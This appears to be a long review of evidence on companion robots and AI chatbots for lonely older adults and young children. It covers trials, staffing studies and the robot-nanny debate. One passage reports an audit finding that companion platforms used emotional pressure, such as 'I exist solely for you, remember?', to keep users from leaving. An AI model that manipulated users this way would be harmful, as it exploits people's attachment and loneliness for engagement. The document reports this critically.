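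Loneliness fell more in nursing homes and other institutions than in people's own homes, which makes sense if residents had less company to begin with. The type of robot made no significant difference, but the comparison between pet robots and voice assistants was so imprecise that either could be much better than the other.

*Autonomous conversational agents for loneliness, social isolation, depression, and anxiety* (Satake, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 17 studies of machines that talk with older people without a human operator. The participants did not have dementia or other cognitive impairment.

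| Outcome | Studies pooled | Average improvement, in standard deviations | Variation between studies beyond chance (I²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 10 | 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) | 47% |
| Depression | 9 | 0.46 (0.33 to 0.60) | 36% |

Depression scores fell by about 1.3 points on a 15-point questionnaire. The results in the table are more consistent than those for robots in general, but every figure is a before-and-after change because too few studies had a usable control group. Satake and colleagues rated one study as high quality, ten as moderate and six as low. In every study, the people assessing the outcomes knew who had used the device. Half the studies had 18 users or fewer.

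### Compared with the same seal switched off

The largest trial of Paro dealt with many of these problems. Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, recruited 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care facilities and randomly assigned each facility to one of three groups. The first group got Paro for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. The second got an identical seal with its robotic features switched off, and the third had usual care.

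Paro is a robotic seal that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. Its sensors let it respond to the person holding it, and it moves its flippers, opens and closes its eyes and sounds like a seal pup. A research assistant handed it over with the same short introduction each time and let the resident do as they liked with it. In earlier trials somebody had helped residents play with the robot, so it was hard to tell whether the robot or the helper had done them good.

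| After ten weeks | Working seal against switched-off seal | Working seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61 of a standard deviation) | Does not apply |
| Talking | More (0.29) | Does not apply |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More (0.20) |
| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation rated by staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

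The robot seal's responses held residents' attention, but by the end of the ten-week trial they had not clearly made anyone happier or calmer than a soft toy did. Residents had shown more pleasure with the working seal than with the switched-off one in the first week, so part of its appeal was probably novelty. Interest in both seals faded over the trial, but less for the working one. By the end, residents looked at the working seal about two and a half times as much as others looked at the switched-off one.

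A few residents became angry during sessions with either seal. Some disliked Paro interrupting them, while others were upset when fellow residents kept handling it or when the assistant took it away.

Five weeks after the sessions ended, the benefits had disappeared. The only significant remaining difference was that residents who had been given the switched-off seal showed less pleasure than those in usual care. There was no sign of a steep decline like the one after Schulz's student visits stopped, but residents had spent only about six and a half hours with Paro in total. Daily access might have helped residents more, or made losing the robot harder for them.

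Each video coder worked on only one group, so a difference between coders could look like a difference between seals, though the coders agreed closely when the researchers checked. Many staff did not complete the agitation questionnaire. Despite these weaknesses, this trial is much more informative than the small studies that dominate the meta-analyses. Moyle and colleagues concluded that a soft toy may be good enough where money is short, and that Paro should fill the times when staff are busy elsewhere, not replace the time they spend with residents.

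### Compared with a dog or a human visitor

William Banks and colleagues at Saint Louis University compared Aibo, Sony's robot dog, with a real dog called Sparky. They divided 38 residents of three nursing homes into three groups, according to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008). One group saw Sparky for 30 minutes a week, another saw Aibo for the same time, and the third saw neither.

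After seven weeks, the group with a real dog and the group with a robot dog were both less lonely than the group with neither, and the difference between the two dog groups was not statistically significant. This doesn't show that the real dog and the robot worked equally well, because with about 13 people in each group, the study would miss a difference of a full standard deviation about three times in ten.

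Marian Banks, one of the researchers, also brought each dog to the resident's room. Both dog groups therefore had a weekly human visitor, while the control group did not. Residents became attached to both Sparky and Aibo, but the most attached residents were not those whose loneliness fell most. If attachment to the dog didn't reduce loneliness, the human visits might have. A fourth group, visited by Banks without a dog, would have tested this.

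Cacchione, Munsterman and colleagues (2023), in *PARO Robot Interaction Decreases Pain and Agitation Scores in Hospitalized Older Adults*, compared Paro, a robotic seal, with human company. They randomly assigned 45 hospital patients with dementia or delirium to two one-hour sessions with Paro, and 42 others to the same amount of time with a research assistant. They scored agitation and pain at the start of each session and every 20 minutes after that. According to the title, scores fell with Paro, but a frightened patient may also calm down when a person sits with them for an hour, so that fall alone does not show that Paro works better than the assistant. The study also tested whether a robot can soothe someone during two hours in hospital, not whether it can keep them company for years.

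### The Tokyo trial, where people wrote the replies

Most of the randomised trials took place in care facilities, but Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, recruited 73 people who lived alone in or near Tokyo and felt lonely. Nearly all were women, and their average age was 82. Half got a small talking robot called BOCCO emo for four weeks, and the others got nothing until the trial ended.

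When a participant told the robot about her day, it sent her words to a trained human operator, who wrote a sympathetic reply for the robot to speak. Operators worked in shifts, so someone was available at any hour, but not always the same person. Relatives could send messages through the robot by smartphone. The robot also delivered automatic greetings, quizzes and reminders about medicine and appointments. Participants exchanged an average of five or six messages a day with it.

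| Average, before and after four weeks | With the robot | Without it | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (20 to 80, lower is better) | 41.2 → 37.4 | 39.3 → 38.9 | −3.1 |
| Well-being (0 to 25, higher is better) | 14.5 → 16.6 | 14.6 → 14.9 | +1.9 |
| Depression (0 to 24, lower is better) | 16.6 → 14.6 | 16.6 → 15.9 | −1.3 (not significant) |
| Contacts with other people per month | 36.6 → 36.8 | 37.3 → 37.4 | +0.1 (not significant) |

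The effect on loneliness is a little under 0.3 standard deviations, about half the average in the 2025 meta-analysis. Murayama and Takase had planned the trial to detect a seven-point difference, because an earlier trial of Paro had found one that large. Participants knew whether they had the robot. They filled in the questionnaires themselves, but employees of one of the companies that ran the service handed them out.

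The trial tested a service in which people wrote most of the personal conversation. It compared the whole service with no service, so the benefit could have come from the operators, the family messages, the reminders or having BOCCO emo in the room. One 90-year-old said that talking to a robot can feel mechanical, but that with BOCCO it was like communicating with a person. A person was writing to her through the robot, and participants said that human-written replies made the conversations feel authentic.

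Murayama and Takase argue that the result probably also applies to fully automatic robots because users of those robots describe similar experiences, but this is weak evidence for a similar effect on loneliness. The closest comparison may be Kahlon and colleagues' trial in Texas, in which telephone calls from volunteers also made isolated adults less lonely. To find out what the robot itself contributed, researchers would need to give a third group the same robot with software writing the replies.

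Loneliness fell in the trial even though the operators changed with the shifts, so lonely people may get some short-term relief from kind strangers who are always available. It is unclear whether they would still value this after a year.

*Participant Characteristics Associated With Loneliness Reduction During a Digital Social Robot Intervention* (Murayama and Takase, 2026) later examined who had improved most, combining the original robot group with the people who got the robot after waiting, for a total of 67 participants. Loneliness tended to fall most among those who had seen or spoken to other people least often beforehand. Each step down across the three levels of contact was associated with an extra fall of about two points.

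This fits the idea that a robot helps people with the least company most, but the analysis had no comparison group, so the least connected participants might have improved more than the others even without a robot. Murayama and Takase present the result as a hypothesis for future trials.

The averages also raise a doubt about the size of the original effect. Loneliness fell by 2.6 points across all 67 people. Since it fell by 3.7 points among the 34 who got the robot first, it must have fallen by only about 1.5 among the 33 who waited. Yet the statistical model estimates that the first group improved about three points less than the second. Murayama and Takase call this difficult to explain. Adjusting for other characteristics can reverse a difference, but the two groups' labels may also have been swapped.

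### Robots that use large language models

The older results may underestimate what a robot can now do for a lonely person, because a chatbot in 2026 can hold a far better conversation than the devices in most of the trials.

There is very little evidence to test this. Only one of the 17 studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a large language model, and their pooled figures exclude it because it did not report the necessary averages. Zhang and Qin (2026), in *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness*, found 32 relevant studies published since 2020 but did not assess any of them for bias. They describe the work on generative AI as newer and less mature than the work on voice assistants and companion robots.

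In *Integrating a Large Language Model Into a Socially Assistive Robot*, Blavette, Dacunha and colleagues (2025) tested a wheeled humanoid robot called ARI with 28 older outpatients at a Paris hospital. Each patient had one session. The first group talked to a version with conventional dialogue software, and the second to a version with a language model.

| | Conventional software | Language model |
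|---|---|---|
| Exchanges in which ARI gave a relevant, coherent answer | 25% | 74.5% |
| Exchanges in which ARI failed to understand | 47% | 17% |
| Usability, rated by patients (out of 100) | 40 | 60 |

The improvement is very large, though the engineers had upgraded other parts of the robot at the same time. The model was also a small one from 2023, so a current one would probably fail much less often. But patients' speech, gestures and emotional expressions did not show significantly more engagement, and the study did not measure loneliness. Most of the example questions were practical, such as where to find the toilet, and a robot can answer those perfectly without being good company.

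The 28 patients may also have been unusually willing to engage with ARI. The researchers recruited 41 patients but excluded those who refused to engage with it, withdrew their consent to filming, or had a session in which it broke down.

### Do robots take human company away?

A robot could relieve some loneliness and still leave a resident worse off if it led staff and relatives to come less often. In the Tokyo trial, participants had as much contact with other people as before. That is mildly reassuring, but the margin of error is about eight contacts a month in either direction, and four weeks gave families little time to change their habits.

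In care homes, the risk that a robot will reduce human contact depends on what the robot does. A monitoring robot that tells the night staff who has got out of bed could save them from checking every room, and a lifting robot could reduce the strain on their backs. Either might leave staff with more time and energy for residents. A companion robot takes over the conversation and comfort that staff would ideally provide with that time, so a manager could more easily treat it as a reason for staff to spend less time with residents.

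Much of the evidence about staffing comes from Japan, where the government subsidises care robots. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) analysed a 2017 survey of 857 nursing homes. About 15 per cent had monitoring robots and 8 per cent had robots for lifting and moving residents. Only 3 per cent had robots for communication, so the study is mostly about machines that do not provide company.

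Homes with robots had 3 to 8 per cent more staff than homes without them, but this could be because well-run homes both buy robots and attract workers. To isolate the effect of the robots, Eggleston and colleagues used the differences in how many robots prefectures planned to subsidise, which seemed to have little to do with local staffing. They estimated that having robots led to 28 per cent more care workers and 39 per cent more nurses, and that managers were less likely to call staff retention a problem.

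An increase in staff is plausible, but 28 per cent is hard to believe. The average home had 42 care workers, so a subsidy of at most about $1,000 per robot would have added about 12 more. All of the increase was in non-regular staff, who often work part-time. The survey did not record working hours, so residents may not have had any more time with staff. In an earlier version of the paper, Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka also found that regular nurses earned less per month in homes with robots. They took this as a sign of a lighter workload, though nurses may not have welcomed the lower pay.

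The same researchers surveyed homes in 2020 and again in 2022 and found more modest results, which they report in a brief for the Cato Institute. Doubling the number of monitoring robots in a home, from an average of about eight, was associated with roughly one extra carer or nurse. Homes that added robots also used restraints less and had fewer cases of bed sores. But robots that help residents move about were associated with more falls, perhaps because frail people attempted more than they could manage.

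These are associations, and a home might have bought robots as part of a wider effort to improve. Restraints and bed sores are also better measures of physical care than of company. *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes*, by Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, addresses displacement more directly. It found that staff effort moved towards "human touch" tasks as robots took over others, but it relied on surveys of the homes and did not time how long anyone spent with a resident.

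*APARC's Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality*, the title of Stanford University's account of the 2026 paper, is therefore too strong. The 2017 survey supports the claim about workers better than the claim about care quality, which the paper did not measure.

In AAGE's *Relatives and Robots*, the anthropologist James Wright describes the seven months he spent in a Japanese care home, watching how staff worked before, during and after a trial of three robots: Paro, the humanoid Pepper and a lifting robot called Hug. The home had 37 care staff for 80 residents, most of whom had dementia or a serious physical disability.

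Asian Robotics Review's *Are Eldercare Robots Ineffective?* quotes Wright's observation that "the care robots themselves required care." Staff at the home had to move the robots, clean them, start them up, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use and put them away. Paro and Pepper did little for residents unless staff joined in. The manager eventually decided that none of the three robots had saved enough work, and the home did not keep them.

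Wright's account and the surveys can both be accurate. The most common robots in the surveys were monitoring systems, which can run in the background, whereas all three of Wright's robots needed someone to bring them to a resident. The lifting robot disappointed too, so a machine that does physical work does not necessarily free up staff. Evidence from one home cannot show how often this happens, but Wright could see extra work that a manager filling in a questionnaire might miss.

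Carers seem to prefer robots that leave the personal side of the job to them. In *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots*, Londoño, Baumann and colleagues (2026) asked 298 carers in the United States, Mexico and Chile about robots that deliver supplies, help patients into bed, monitor vital signs or help people move around. Most liked the idea, especially for fetching, carrying and heavy physical work. They worried about whether the robots would be dependable, who would supervise them and whether carers would lose their jobs. Because they were judging descriptions, they may be more optimistic than Wright's care workers, who had used robots at work.

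### Outcomes beyond mood and loneliness

None of the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed used a validated measure of social isolation, which is the most surprising gap in the evidence. A robot could have made people feel less lonely while they saw fewer people, and the studies would not have detected it. To check for this in care homes, researchers would need to record how long staff and visitors spend with each resident before and after a companion robot arrives, which none of the trials above did.

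There is a little evidence on physical activity. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia*, a meta-analysis, includes a further report from the Australian Paro trial, in which residents with the robot took fewer steps during the day and at night. Fewer steps at night could mean restless people were sleeping better, but fewer during the day could mean they were getting less exercise. *Increasing efficiency and well-being?*, a review of whether such devices help both residents and staff, cites two studies in which Paro reduced the need for psychiatric medication. If larger trials confirmed this, it would be valuable because antipsychotic drugs carry risks for people with dementia.

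The trials above do not show whether companion robots help older people live longer, stay out of hospital or remain able to look after themselves. They also mostly do not measure control, being known or being useful to others, which all seem to matter in old age. A robot might provide some of these. People can switch a robot off, which gives them more control than they have over a talkative visitor, and some people with dementia may enjoy looking after a robot seal.

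None of the studies that Satake and colleagues reviewed lasted longer than four months, and the Tokyo trial lasted only one month. By the sixth month, a widow who liked her robot in the first may be bored with it, or she may depend on it and have stopped ringing her friends.

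## Does the inference from institutions to robots hold?

In 2010 the journal *Interaction Studies* devoted an issue to robot nannies. It opened with an article by Noel and Amanda Sharkey, *The crying shame of robot nannies*, and specialists in robotics and child development wrote replies. Jones (2018), in *Concerning the Apperception of Robot-Assisted Childcare*, counts 29 contributors. The Sharkeys did not number the steps of their argument, but it runs roughly like this:

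1. Young children who get adequate physical care but little personal response suffer lasting harm.
2. The harm comes from the missing relationship with a sensitive, consistent carer.
3. Robots cannot provide such a relationship, and will not be able to in the near future.
4. A child in the near-exclusive care of a robot would therefore probably suffer similar harm.

Testing the conclusion by experiment would be unethical, so the Sharkeys drew on developmental psychology instead, in what they called a "smash and grab raid". In *Robot nannies get a wheel in the door*, their response to the commentaries, Sharkey and Sharkey (2010) explain that they deliberately chose the extreme case, much as engineers often push a system until it breaks and then work backwards to find where the trouble began. They thought that occasional use of a robot might do no more harm than a few hours of television, so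 showing that an hour with a robot is harmless does not refute them.

### What the orphanages can support

The Sharkeys relied mostly on evidence from Romania, citing early results from the Bucharest trial and a brain-imaging study of Romanian orphans. The St. Petersburg baby homes are better evidence for their case, because material care there was adequate. The claim that unresponsive care does harm is well supported for children who enter an institution as babies, but much less so for those who enter at five or later, as most of the institutional children in Whetten and colleagues' survey did.

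It is harder to show that the missing relationship causes the harm, because a lack of stimulation could also explain it. Responsive care and a lasting bond may also have different effects. When Dettmer and colleagues gave newborn monkeys extra face-to-face time with people, about a dozen carers took turns so that no infant would become attached to one of them. The infants still became more interested in other monkeys, so some benefits of responsive care seem not to require a bond. A machine might provide those benefits without becoming an attachment figure, but judging by the London nurseries, much of the social harm would probably remain.

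### Responding and understanding

The Sharkeys accepted that robots could respond promptly to a child but doubted that they could respond appropriately, because that requires some grasp of why the child is upset. A girl who has lost a toy needs a different response from a girl whom someone has hurt, and a carer may also know that the child's parents had a row the night before. The Sharkeys warned that a robot which simply told every sad-looking child to cheer up would sometimes get it wrong. Gabbo, the soft toy in the Cambridge study, later gave a sad three-year-old almost exactly that response.

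They also described an experiment in which ten-month-old babies crawl towards what looks like a sheer drop but is safely covered with clear plastic. The babies look at their mothers' faces. If the mother smiles and nods, they carry on towards a toy on the far side, and if she looks afraid, they back away. A robot could easily smile or frown at a baby. To guide the baby safely, it would also have to predict what the baby was about to do and judge whether that was sensible for this particular child.

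Tony Belpaeme and Anthony Morse were the least worried of the commentators. In *Time will tell why it is too early to worry* (2010), they pointed out that societies already delegate childcare to schools and others. According to the Sharkeys' response, they also rejected the comparison with Harlow's artificial mothers, because robots would be far better at social interaction than those mothers and could keep children engaged for long periods. The Sharkeys replied that long engagement was part of the problem, because children would spend more hours with an inadequate carer.

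That reply assumes the robot is inadequate, which is the point in dispute. But Belpaeme and Morse's objection is also limited. The monkeys raised with moving surrogate mothers or dogs did better than those with motionless surrogates, yet still did not grow up like monkeys raised by their own kind. A robot could likewise be much better than a cloth dummy and still fall well short of what an infant needs.

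Jean Mercer, a developmental psychologist, suggested a more useful comparison, with depressed mothers. They often give their babies too little emotional feedback, and the babies tend to be slower to develop language and can look inappropriately sad. Mercer thought that if a human mother who lives with her baby can fall short in this way, a robot had little chance of doing better.

Andries, Cowley and colleagues (2018), a group of infant mental health students and their teachers in South Africa, were more hopeful about the technology. In *Could or should a robot rear a baby?*, they suggested that a robot might learn the second-by-second exchanges between mother and baby. Engineers could program it to get things right only about 70 per cent of the time, since perfect mothering may have dangers of its own. A robot would also never be exhausted or troubled by its own childhood. Even so, they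 expected robots to be consistent but insensitive carers at best.

### What fluent conversation has changed

The Sharkeys were looking 5 to 15 years ahead, a period that ended in 2025. They expected robots to hold superficially convincing conversations with young children within 5 to 10 years, which was slightly early but broadly right. They also thought robots might soon be able to keep children safe and meet their physical needs for as long as required, but physical care has progressed much more slowly. The AI toys that families bought can chat with a child but cannot change a nappy, whereas the 2010 argument was about a machine that could feed and protect a child but not relate to her.

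Fluent conversation has made it much easier for people to become attached to machines. In *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, De Freitas (2026) argues that users of AI companions (chatbots built for continuing relationships) show all the usual markers of attachment. They keep the companion close, are distressed when they lose it, turn to it for comfort and use it as a secure base, though De Freitas considers the evidence for the last of these the most tentative. Users of one such app, Replika, rated their companion as closer than anyone in their lives except a family member. They expected to mourn it more than any other technology they were asked about, though less than a pet.

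Petters and colleagues predicted in 2010 that a child with a human carer might become familiar with a robot, and even retreat to it when upset, but would probably not mourn it. Some children did mourn Moxie, which counts against the last part of that prediction. However, De Freitas's evidence comes from adults and teenagers, who had years of human relationships before they opened the app, so it cannot show that a baby could learn from a machine how relationships work.

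Signs of attachment also describe the user's behaviour rather than the care provided, which is what the Sharkeys' argument depends on. A strong bond with a chatbot could therefore make their worry more serious, because it would give the child a reason to stay with a carer that was not meeting her needs.

In experiments with adults that De Freitas describes, talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to a stranger, but the relief did not build up over a week of daily use. In another study of adults, texting a randomly chosen person every day reduced loneliness more than texting a chatbot. The human pairs had met briefly first, which may have given them an advantage.

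Better language can also make a machine worse as a secure base. An audit of five major companion platforms found that all of them used emotional pressure when people tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" De Freitas thinks these appeals work by making users feel responsible for the machine. A company that earns money from engagement has a reason to keep a child talking.

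Conversation does not meet several of a child's needs. Evers and Farisco list touch, smell, eye contact and the feel of a carer's skin and heartbeat among a developing infant's needs, and think current robots lack the kind of body that can meet some of them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats physical contact as a basic source of security for children, and finds no conclusive evidence on whether AI can replace human carers over the long term. A chatbot also cannot pick up a baby at night or commit to caring for her until she grows up.

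Sensitivity is the feature most likely to change. Designers have begun to aim for it, as with *DinoCompanion* (2025), a children's robot based on attachment theory. If such robots learned to read a child's distress well, the claim that machines lack what children need would become weaker for a talkative five-year-old but remain fairly strong for a baby, who depends much more on being held.

### Would anyone leave a child with a robot for that long?

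In *Why Robot Nannies Probably Won't Do Much Psychological Damage*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson agreed with many of the Sharkeys' points but thought their scenario unlikely. She expected parents to use robots much as they use television. She thought no company would want to be liable for a damaged child, so manufacturers would sell robots as toys or monitors, with a disclaimer on the box. Parents would discover for themselves that a robot could keep a child busy, but someone responsible would still have to be near enough to deal with an emergency.

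The Sharkeys accepted that robots would probably arrive in this way, but this did not reassure them. They discussed a scenario from another commentator, Blay Whitby, in which parents start with good intentions and strict limits but gradually relax them under the pressure of long working hours. A robot that begins by helping in the kitchen could end up doing much of the childcare without anyone deciding that it should.

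Companies have since acted in ways that fit both accounts. In 2005 the electronics company NEC announced a "Childcare Robot", but Jones found that later makers preferred terms such as "companion" and "home robot". That is close to what Bryson predicted. But in 2016 the founder of Avatar Mind described its child-sized robot iPal as perfect for the hours between the end of school and the parents' return from work. After criticism, the company removed from its English website a page about monitoring a child while the parents were away.

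Bryson raised a worry that the Sharkeys had not. Because robots are more predictable than people, some children might come to prefer them, bond less with their parents and friends, and still prefer machines as adults. Bryson and Bogani (2021) repeated the concern in *Robot Nannies Will Not Love* and said they knew of no research on it, though they thought serious psychological damage unlikely. The Qrobot trial, in which autistic children became calmer but no more sociable, is consistent with Bryson's worry but has other explanations. If she is right, a child could lose human contact even in a home where the parents were available and willing, because the child would be choosing the machine.

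Petters and colleagues focused more on the parents. They expected the child's main bond to stay with the human carer, so whether the child learned to rely on that person would matter more than the quality of the robot. A parent could strengthen or damage that trust by how she used the robot.

The Sharkeys quoted online reviews of a Hello Kitty robot that illustrate the point. One reviewer, who worked from home in the evenings, reported finding her 18-month-old asleep around the robot at one in the morning, and was glad not to have heard "those heartbreaking lonely cries". The Sharkeys could not authenticate the reviews, and parts of them read like satire. Andries and colleagues nevertheless presented them as answers parents had given in interviews. If the story is true, the lack of adult attention was probably a bigger problem for the child than the robot's conversation.

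### How a home with a robot differs from an institution

Children in the baby homes lived there day and night, while most children with robots see their parents every day. Evidence from ordinary day care suggests that this difference matters a great deal. *Mental Health and Social Development Effects of the Abecedarian Approach* describes an American programme in which infants spent their days in group care. These infants were no more likely than others to be insecurely attached to their mothers. When both the mother and a favourite teacher were present, the children overwhelmingly stayed near their mothers and went to them for help with problems. If good human carers don't displace parents during day care, a robot probably won't either.

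But part-time care may still do harm. The Sharkeys cite a study of three- to five-year-olds in day care. Children with attentive carers had levels of the stress hormone cortisol similar to those of children at home, while children in groups with less individual attention had higher levels. Two other commentators, Zoll and Spielhagen, thought that even short periods with a robot might affect how a child forms attachments, because a robot, unlike a television, encourages a child to form a relationship with it. They wanted evidence that robots benefit children, not just that they do no harm, before anyone used them.

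The kibbutz study, *Sleeping Out of Home in a Kibbutz Communal Arrangement*, found that fewer of the babies who slept communally were securely attached, which is a reason for caution about leaving babies with a robot at night. About 50 women took turns on night duty over six months, so a frightened baby could hardly get to know them all. A robot would be the same every night and could respond at once, but it still could not cuddle the baby properly. The result also may not apply to every night away from a mother, since *Attachment Goes to Court* points out that it is weak evidence about nights with a separated father whom the child knows well.

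Commentators disagreed about how a child's age affects the risk. Javier Movellan, one of the researchers behind the QRIO study, advised caution before 12 months but thought older children would be safe because they had already formed their main attachments. Javier Ruiz-del-Solar set the threshold at five, and thought a robot could keep older children company when they would otherwise be home alone. Wendell Wallach doubted that a baby rocked to sleep by a robot would be worse off than one left alone in a cot, and the Sharkeys agreed on this point. Petters and colleagues thought caring for children became harder as they grew, because a carer has to explain the world to them as well as keep them safe.

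They may all be right about different parts of the job. But the children's ages complicate the inference from institutions. The best evidence of harm concerns babies and toddlers, who are the least likely to own one of the talking toys on sale in 2026, since those were for children of three and up.

Institutions also lacked more than responsive care. Children in St. Petersburg changed groups and carers repeatedly, and Harlow's monkeys had no playmates. A child with a robot at home still has her own bed, her family and perhaps a brother. Torras, another of the 2010 commentators, noted that robot nannies "do not come and go" as human ones do, although Moxie's owners faced losing their robots when the manufacturer closed. The comparison can also favour the institution, since an only child who spent every afternoon with a robot might see fewer other children than a child in an orphanage does.

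Unlike a baby, an 80-year-old woman can usually agree to have a robot, complain about it and switch it off. The argument about attachment in infancy hardly applies to her. The evidence on control, company and loss in later life does apply, but it points to different risks. She might be unable to refuse the machine, or she might see her daughter less often because of it. Consent is also more complicated if she has dementia, or if her family has already bought the robot and seems to hope she will say yes.

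The inference is therefore fairly strong for a robot that raises a baby almost alone, though no such case is known, and weak for a toy that a four-year-old talks to for an hour after nursery. Between these cases, much depends on whether the machine takes over care when the child most needs someone, such as at night or when she is ill.

### Is a robot better than nothing?

The Sharkeys conceded that a robot would be better than nothing in conditions like those in the Romanian orphanages. Andries and colleagues thought the same might be true in large orphanages generally, or for children with neglectful or abusive parents. Evers and Farisco agreed that an emotionally neutral robot would arguably be better than a violent carer, but warned that a child raised mostly by robots might find ordinary human emotion frightening.

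These judgements are plausible if a robot and the existing care are the only options, but they rarely are. A violent father is a reason to find a child another family. In Bucharest, an institution could easily have seemed the only option until the researchers paid for foster care. If someone had offered the institutions a convincing robot instead, the institutions might have seemed acceptable for longer.

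The Sharkeys wanted robots to be a last resort, and feared that people would use the "better than nothing" argument wherever money was short and the real need was for more staff and better regulation. A robot can improve one child's evening and still make it easier for a government to avoid hiring staff. Japanese nursing homes with robots tended to have more staff, though, so this outcome isn't inevitable.

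The alternative to a robot also varies from country to country. Evers and Farisco report that 86 per cent of Swedish children aged one to five attended nursery in 2022, whereas Italian nurseries had places for at most 28 per cent of young children, against a European target of 45 per cent. A robot would be far more useful to an Italian mother without a nursery place than to a Swedish mother with one. But the Italian shortage results partly from political decisions. Evers and Farisco also worry that if home robots became cheaper than nurseries, a government could be tempted to replace nurseries that already work well.

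Leaving a very young child alone may not even be legal. The Sharkeys describe a 2004 British case in which parents left their 16-month-old alone at home about three times, for up to three hours each time, while they went to work. Both received two-year prison sentences, although there was no evidence of physical harm. The Sharkeys thought the parents would probably not have faced prosecution if they had been in another room with a baby monitor.

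A robot that could guard the child and summon a parent within minutes would fall between these cases, and would make neglect harder to prove. Without the robot, such parents would have to stay at home or find a babysitter, so it would make it easier to leave a child without an adult more than it would help a child who would have been left alone anyway.

The argument is often more convincing for older adults, because some of them have nobody. Leineweber and colleagues quote a paper on the pandemic which says that sociable robots "afford companionship where it is lacking". That was probably true for a care home resident in April 2020, who could do nothing about the visiting ban. Governments and care homes could lift it, though, and some Dutch homes let families back in the following month. A resident might therefore sensibly accept a robot seal, but the manager who offers it should still have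 to explain why no visitor is coming.

### Deception and dignity

Some philosophers would object to a companion robot even if it made a lonely man happier, took no human contact away from him and never broke down. In 2002 Robert Sparrow argued that to benefit much from a robot pet, its owner must "systematically delude themselves" about what the relationship is. He argued that people have a duty, though a weak one, to see the world accurately, and that it is wrong to design a machine that encourages them not to. A trial showing that the robot reduced loneliness would not answer this objection, because the improvement would depend on the delusion.

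Sparrow's claim about owners seems too strong. Many people know that a robot seal is a machine and enjoy stroking it anyway, much as they cry at films they know are fiction. People with advanced dementia may believe that the seal is alive, but it is odd to accuse them of failing in a duty to see the world accurately. If anyone is at fault, it is the person who gives them the seal and lets them believe it.

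The Sharkeys took a more moderate view of deception in childhood. They saw nothing wrong with a puppet show, or with a robot that inspires children at school. They thought the illusion became harmful when it drew a child into a false relationship or led parents to overestimate the robot. Their objection, unlike Sparrow's, depends largely on consequences. Belpaeme and Morse replied that carers encourage false beliefs in children all the time. But parents usually do so for the child's amusement and can stop when they like, whereas a company may have a financial stake in the belief.

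Telling children that a robot is a machine may not change how they relate to it. Andries and colleagues quote the robot ethicist Alan Winfield, who thinks designers should make a robot's machine nature transparent, but they point out that babies and young children would not understand. Older children may not be persuaded either. The Sharkeys describe a study in which 60 children aged 5 to 13 met two robots at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. When a robot failed to speak, children explained that it was deaf, shy or asleep. After researchers showed them how the robots worked, the children still seemed to regard the robots as possible friends.

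It can also be hard to tell what a child believes. In another study, preschoolers described a robot dog and a stuffed dog in much the same way, but mistreated the stuffed one 184 times and the robot 39 times. They may have thought the robot was more alive than they said, or just been nervous of a toy that moved.

Evers and Farisco note that tired parents and nurses often show warmth they do not feel. If faked affection were always wrong, much ordinary care would be wrong too. Human carers still differ from robots, since a nurse who fakes a smile at the end of a shift may mean it the next morning. Bryson and Bogani, who are not very worried about psychological harm, say plainly that the robots "will not love our children".

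Dignity is a separate problem from deception, because people can be treated disrespectfully without being fooled. In a 2012 paper on older adults, the Sharkeys listed objectification, loss of control and infantilisation among the risks of robot care. Leineweber and colleagues found similar concerns across the literature, including that toy-like robots could make users seem childish. A retired judge, for example, might enjoy a furry robot seal in private but hate for her former colleagues to see her with it. Some writers also feared that robots would meet emotional needs only superficially.

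Human care can be undignified too. Leineweber and colleagues report the argument that a machine may intrude less on a person's privacy than a human carer, and that it can treat people alike whatever their age, race or gender. Some people would much rather have a robot than a stranger help them use the toilet. A competent adult can say which she prefers. If she can no longer say, her family and carers have to judge from what they know of her, including what used to embarrass her or make her laugh.

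## How should a deployment be tested before and after it starts?

The same robot can add to human care in one home and replace it in another, and its effect in either home can reverse within months. A buyer can't predict the effect from a manufacturer's trial, so someone has to check how people in that home behave before the robot arrives, while it is there and after it leaves.

### Before the robot arrives

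The family or manager should start by naming the care that the machine will take over, precisely enough that someone could check it later. They should write "the 15 minutes after supper when a carer sits with Mrs Patel" or "the bedtime story on the three nights when Dad works late" rather than "companionship". They should also write down how many hours a day the person will be alone with the machine, because with enough hours, supplementary care becomes sole care. A manager who expects the robot to save staff two hours a day should decide in advance which residents will get that time, because otherwise it will probably go to other duties.

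The comparison also has to fit the question. Usual care or a switched-off robot is enough for some purposes, but testing whether the robot makes up for missing people requires comparing it with a person who visits for the same length of time. For a talking toy, that would be an adult who reads or plays with the child for as long as the toy would have.

A buyer can also compare the robot with the human care the same money would buy. At an assumed $30 an hour, the $29,950 list price of the Marquises' robot would pay for about 1,000 hours of a care worker's time, or just under three hours a day for a year. The robot should last longer than a year, and some families can't find anyone to hire, so it may still be the better purchase.

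Researchers can randomise households individually, but in care homes they usually need to randomise whole homes, because residents share staff and would probably share the robots too.

Observers should then count human contact for at least two weeks before the robot arrives, and repeat the count in the same way at intervals afterwards. They need separate totals for social time and physical care, and for staff, relatives and other residents, since a rise in one can hide a fall in another. Staff will probably chat more when someone is watching, so the comparison homes need observers too. The robot's log can't replace these counts because it only records how long a resident talked to the robot, so it won't show which people have stopped visiting.

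### Measuring relationships as well as mood

| What to measure | Young children | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of human contact | Conversational turns, counted from a recorder the child wears for a day | Timed observations, visitors' book, telephone calls |
| Quality of human contact | Filmed play, rated for the carer's sensitivity | Quality of Interactions Schedule |
| Relationships | Strange Situation at about 12 to 18 months; Attachment Q-Sort from one to five years | Lubben Social Network Scale |
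| Mood | Questionnaires for parents and nursery staff | UCLA Loneliness Scale; observed mood in severe dementia |
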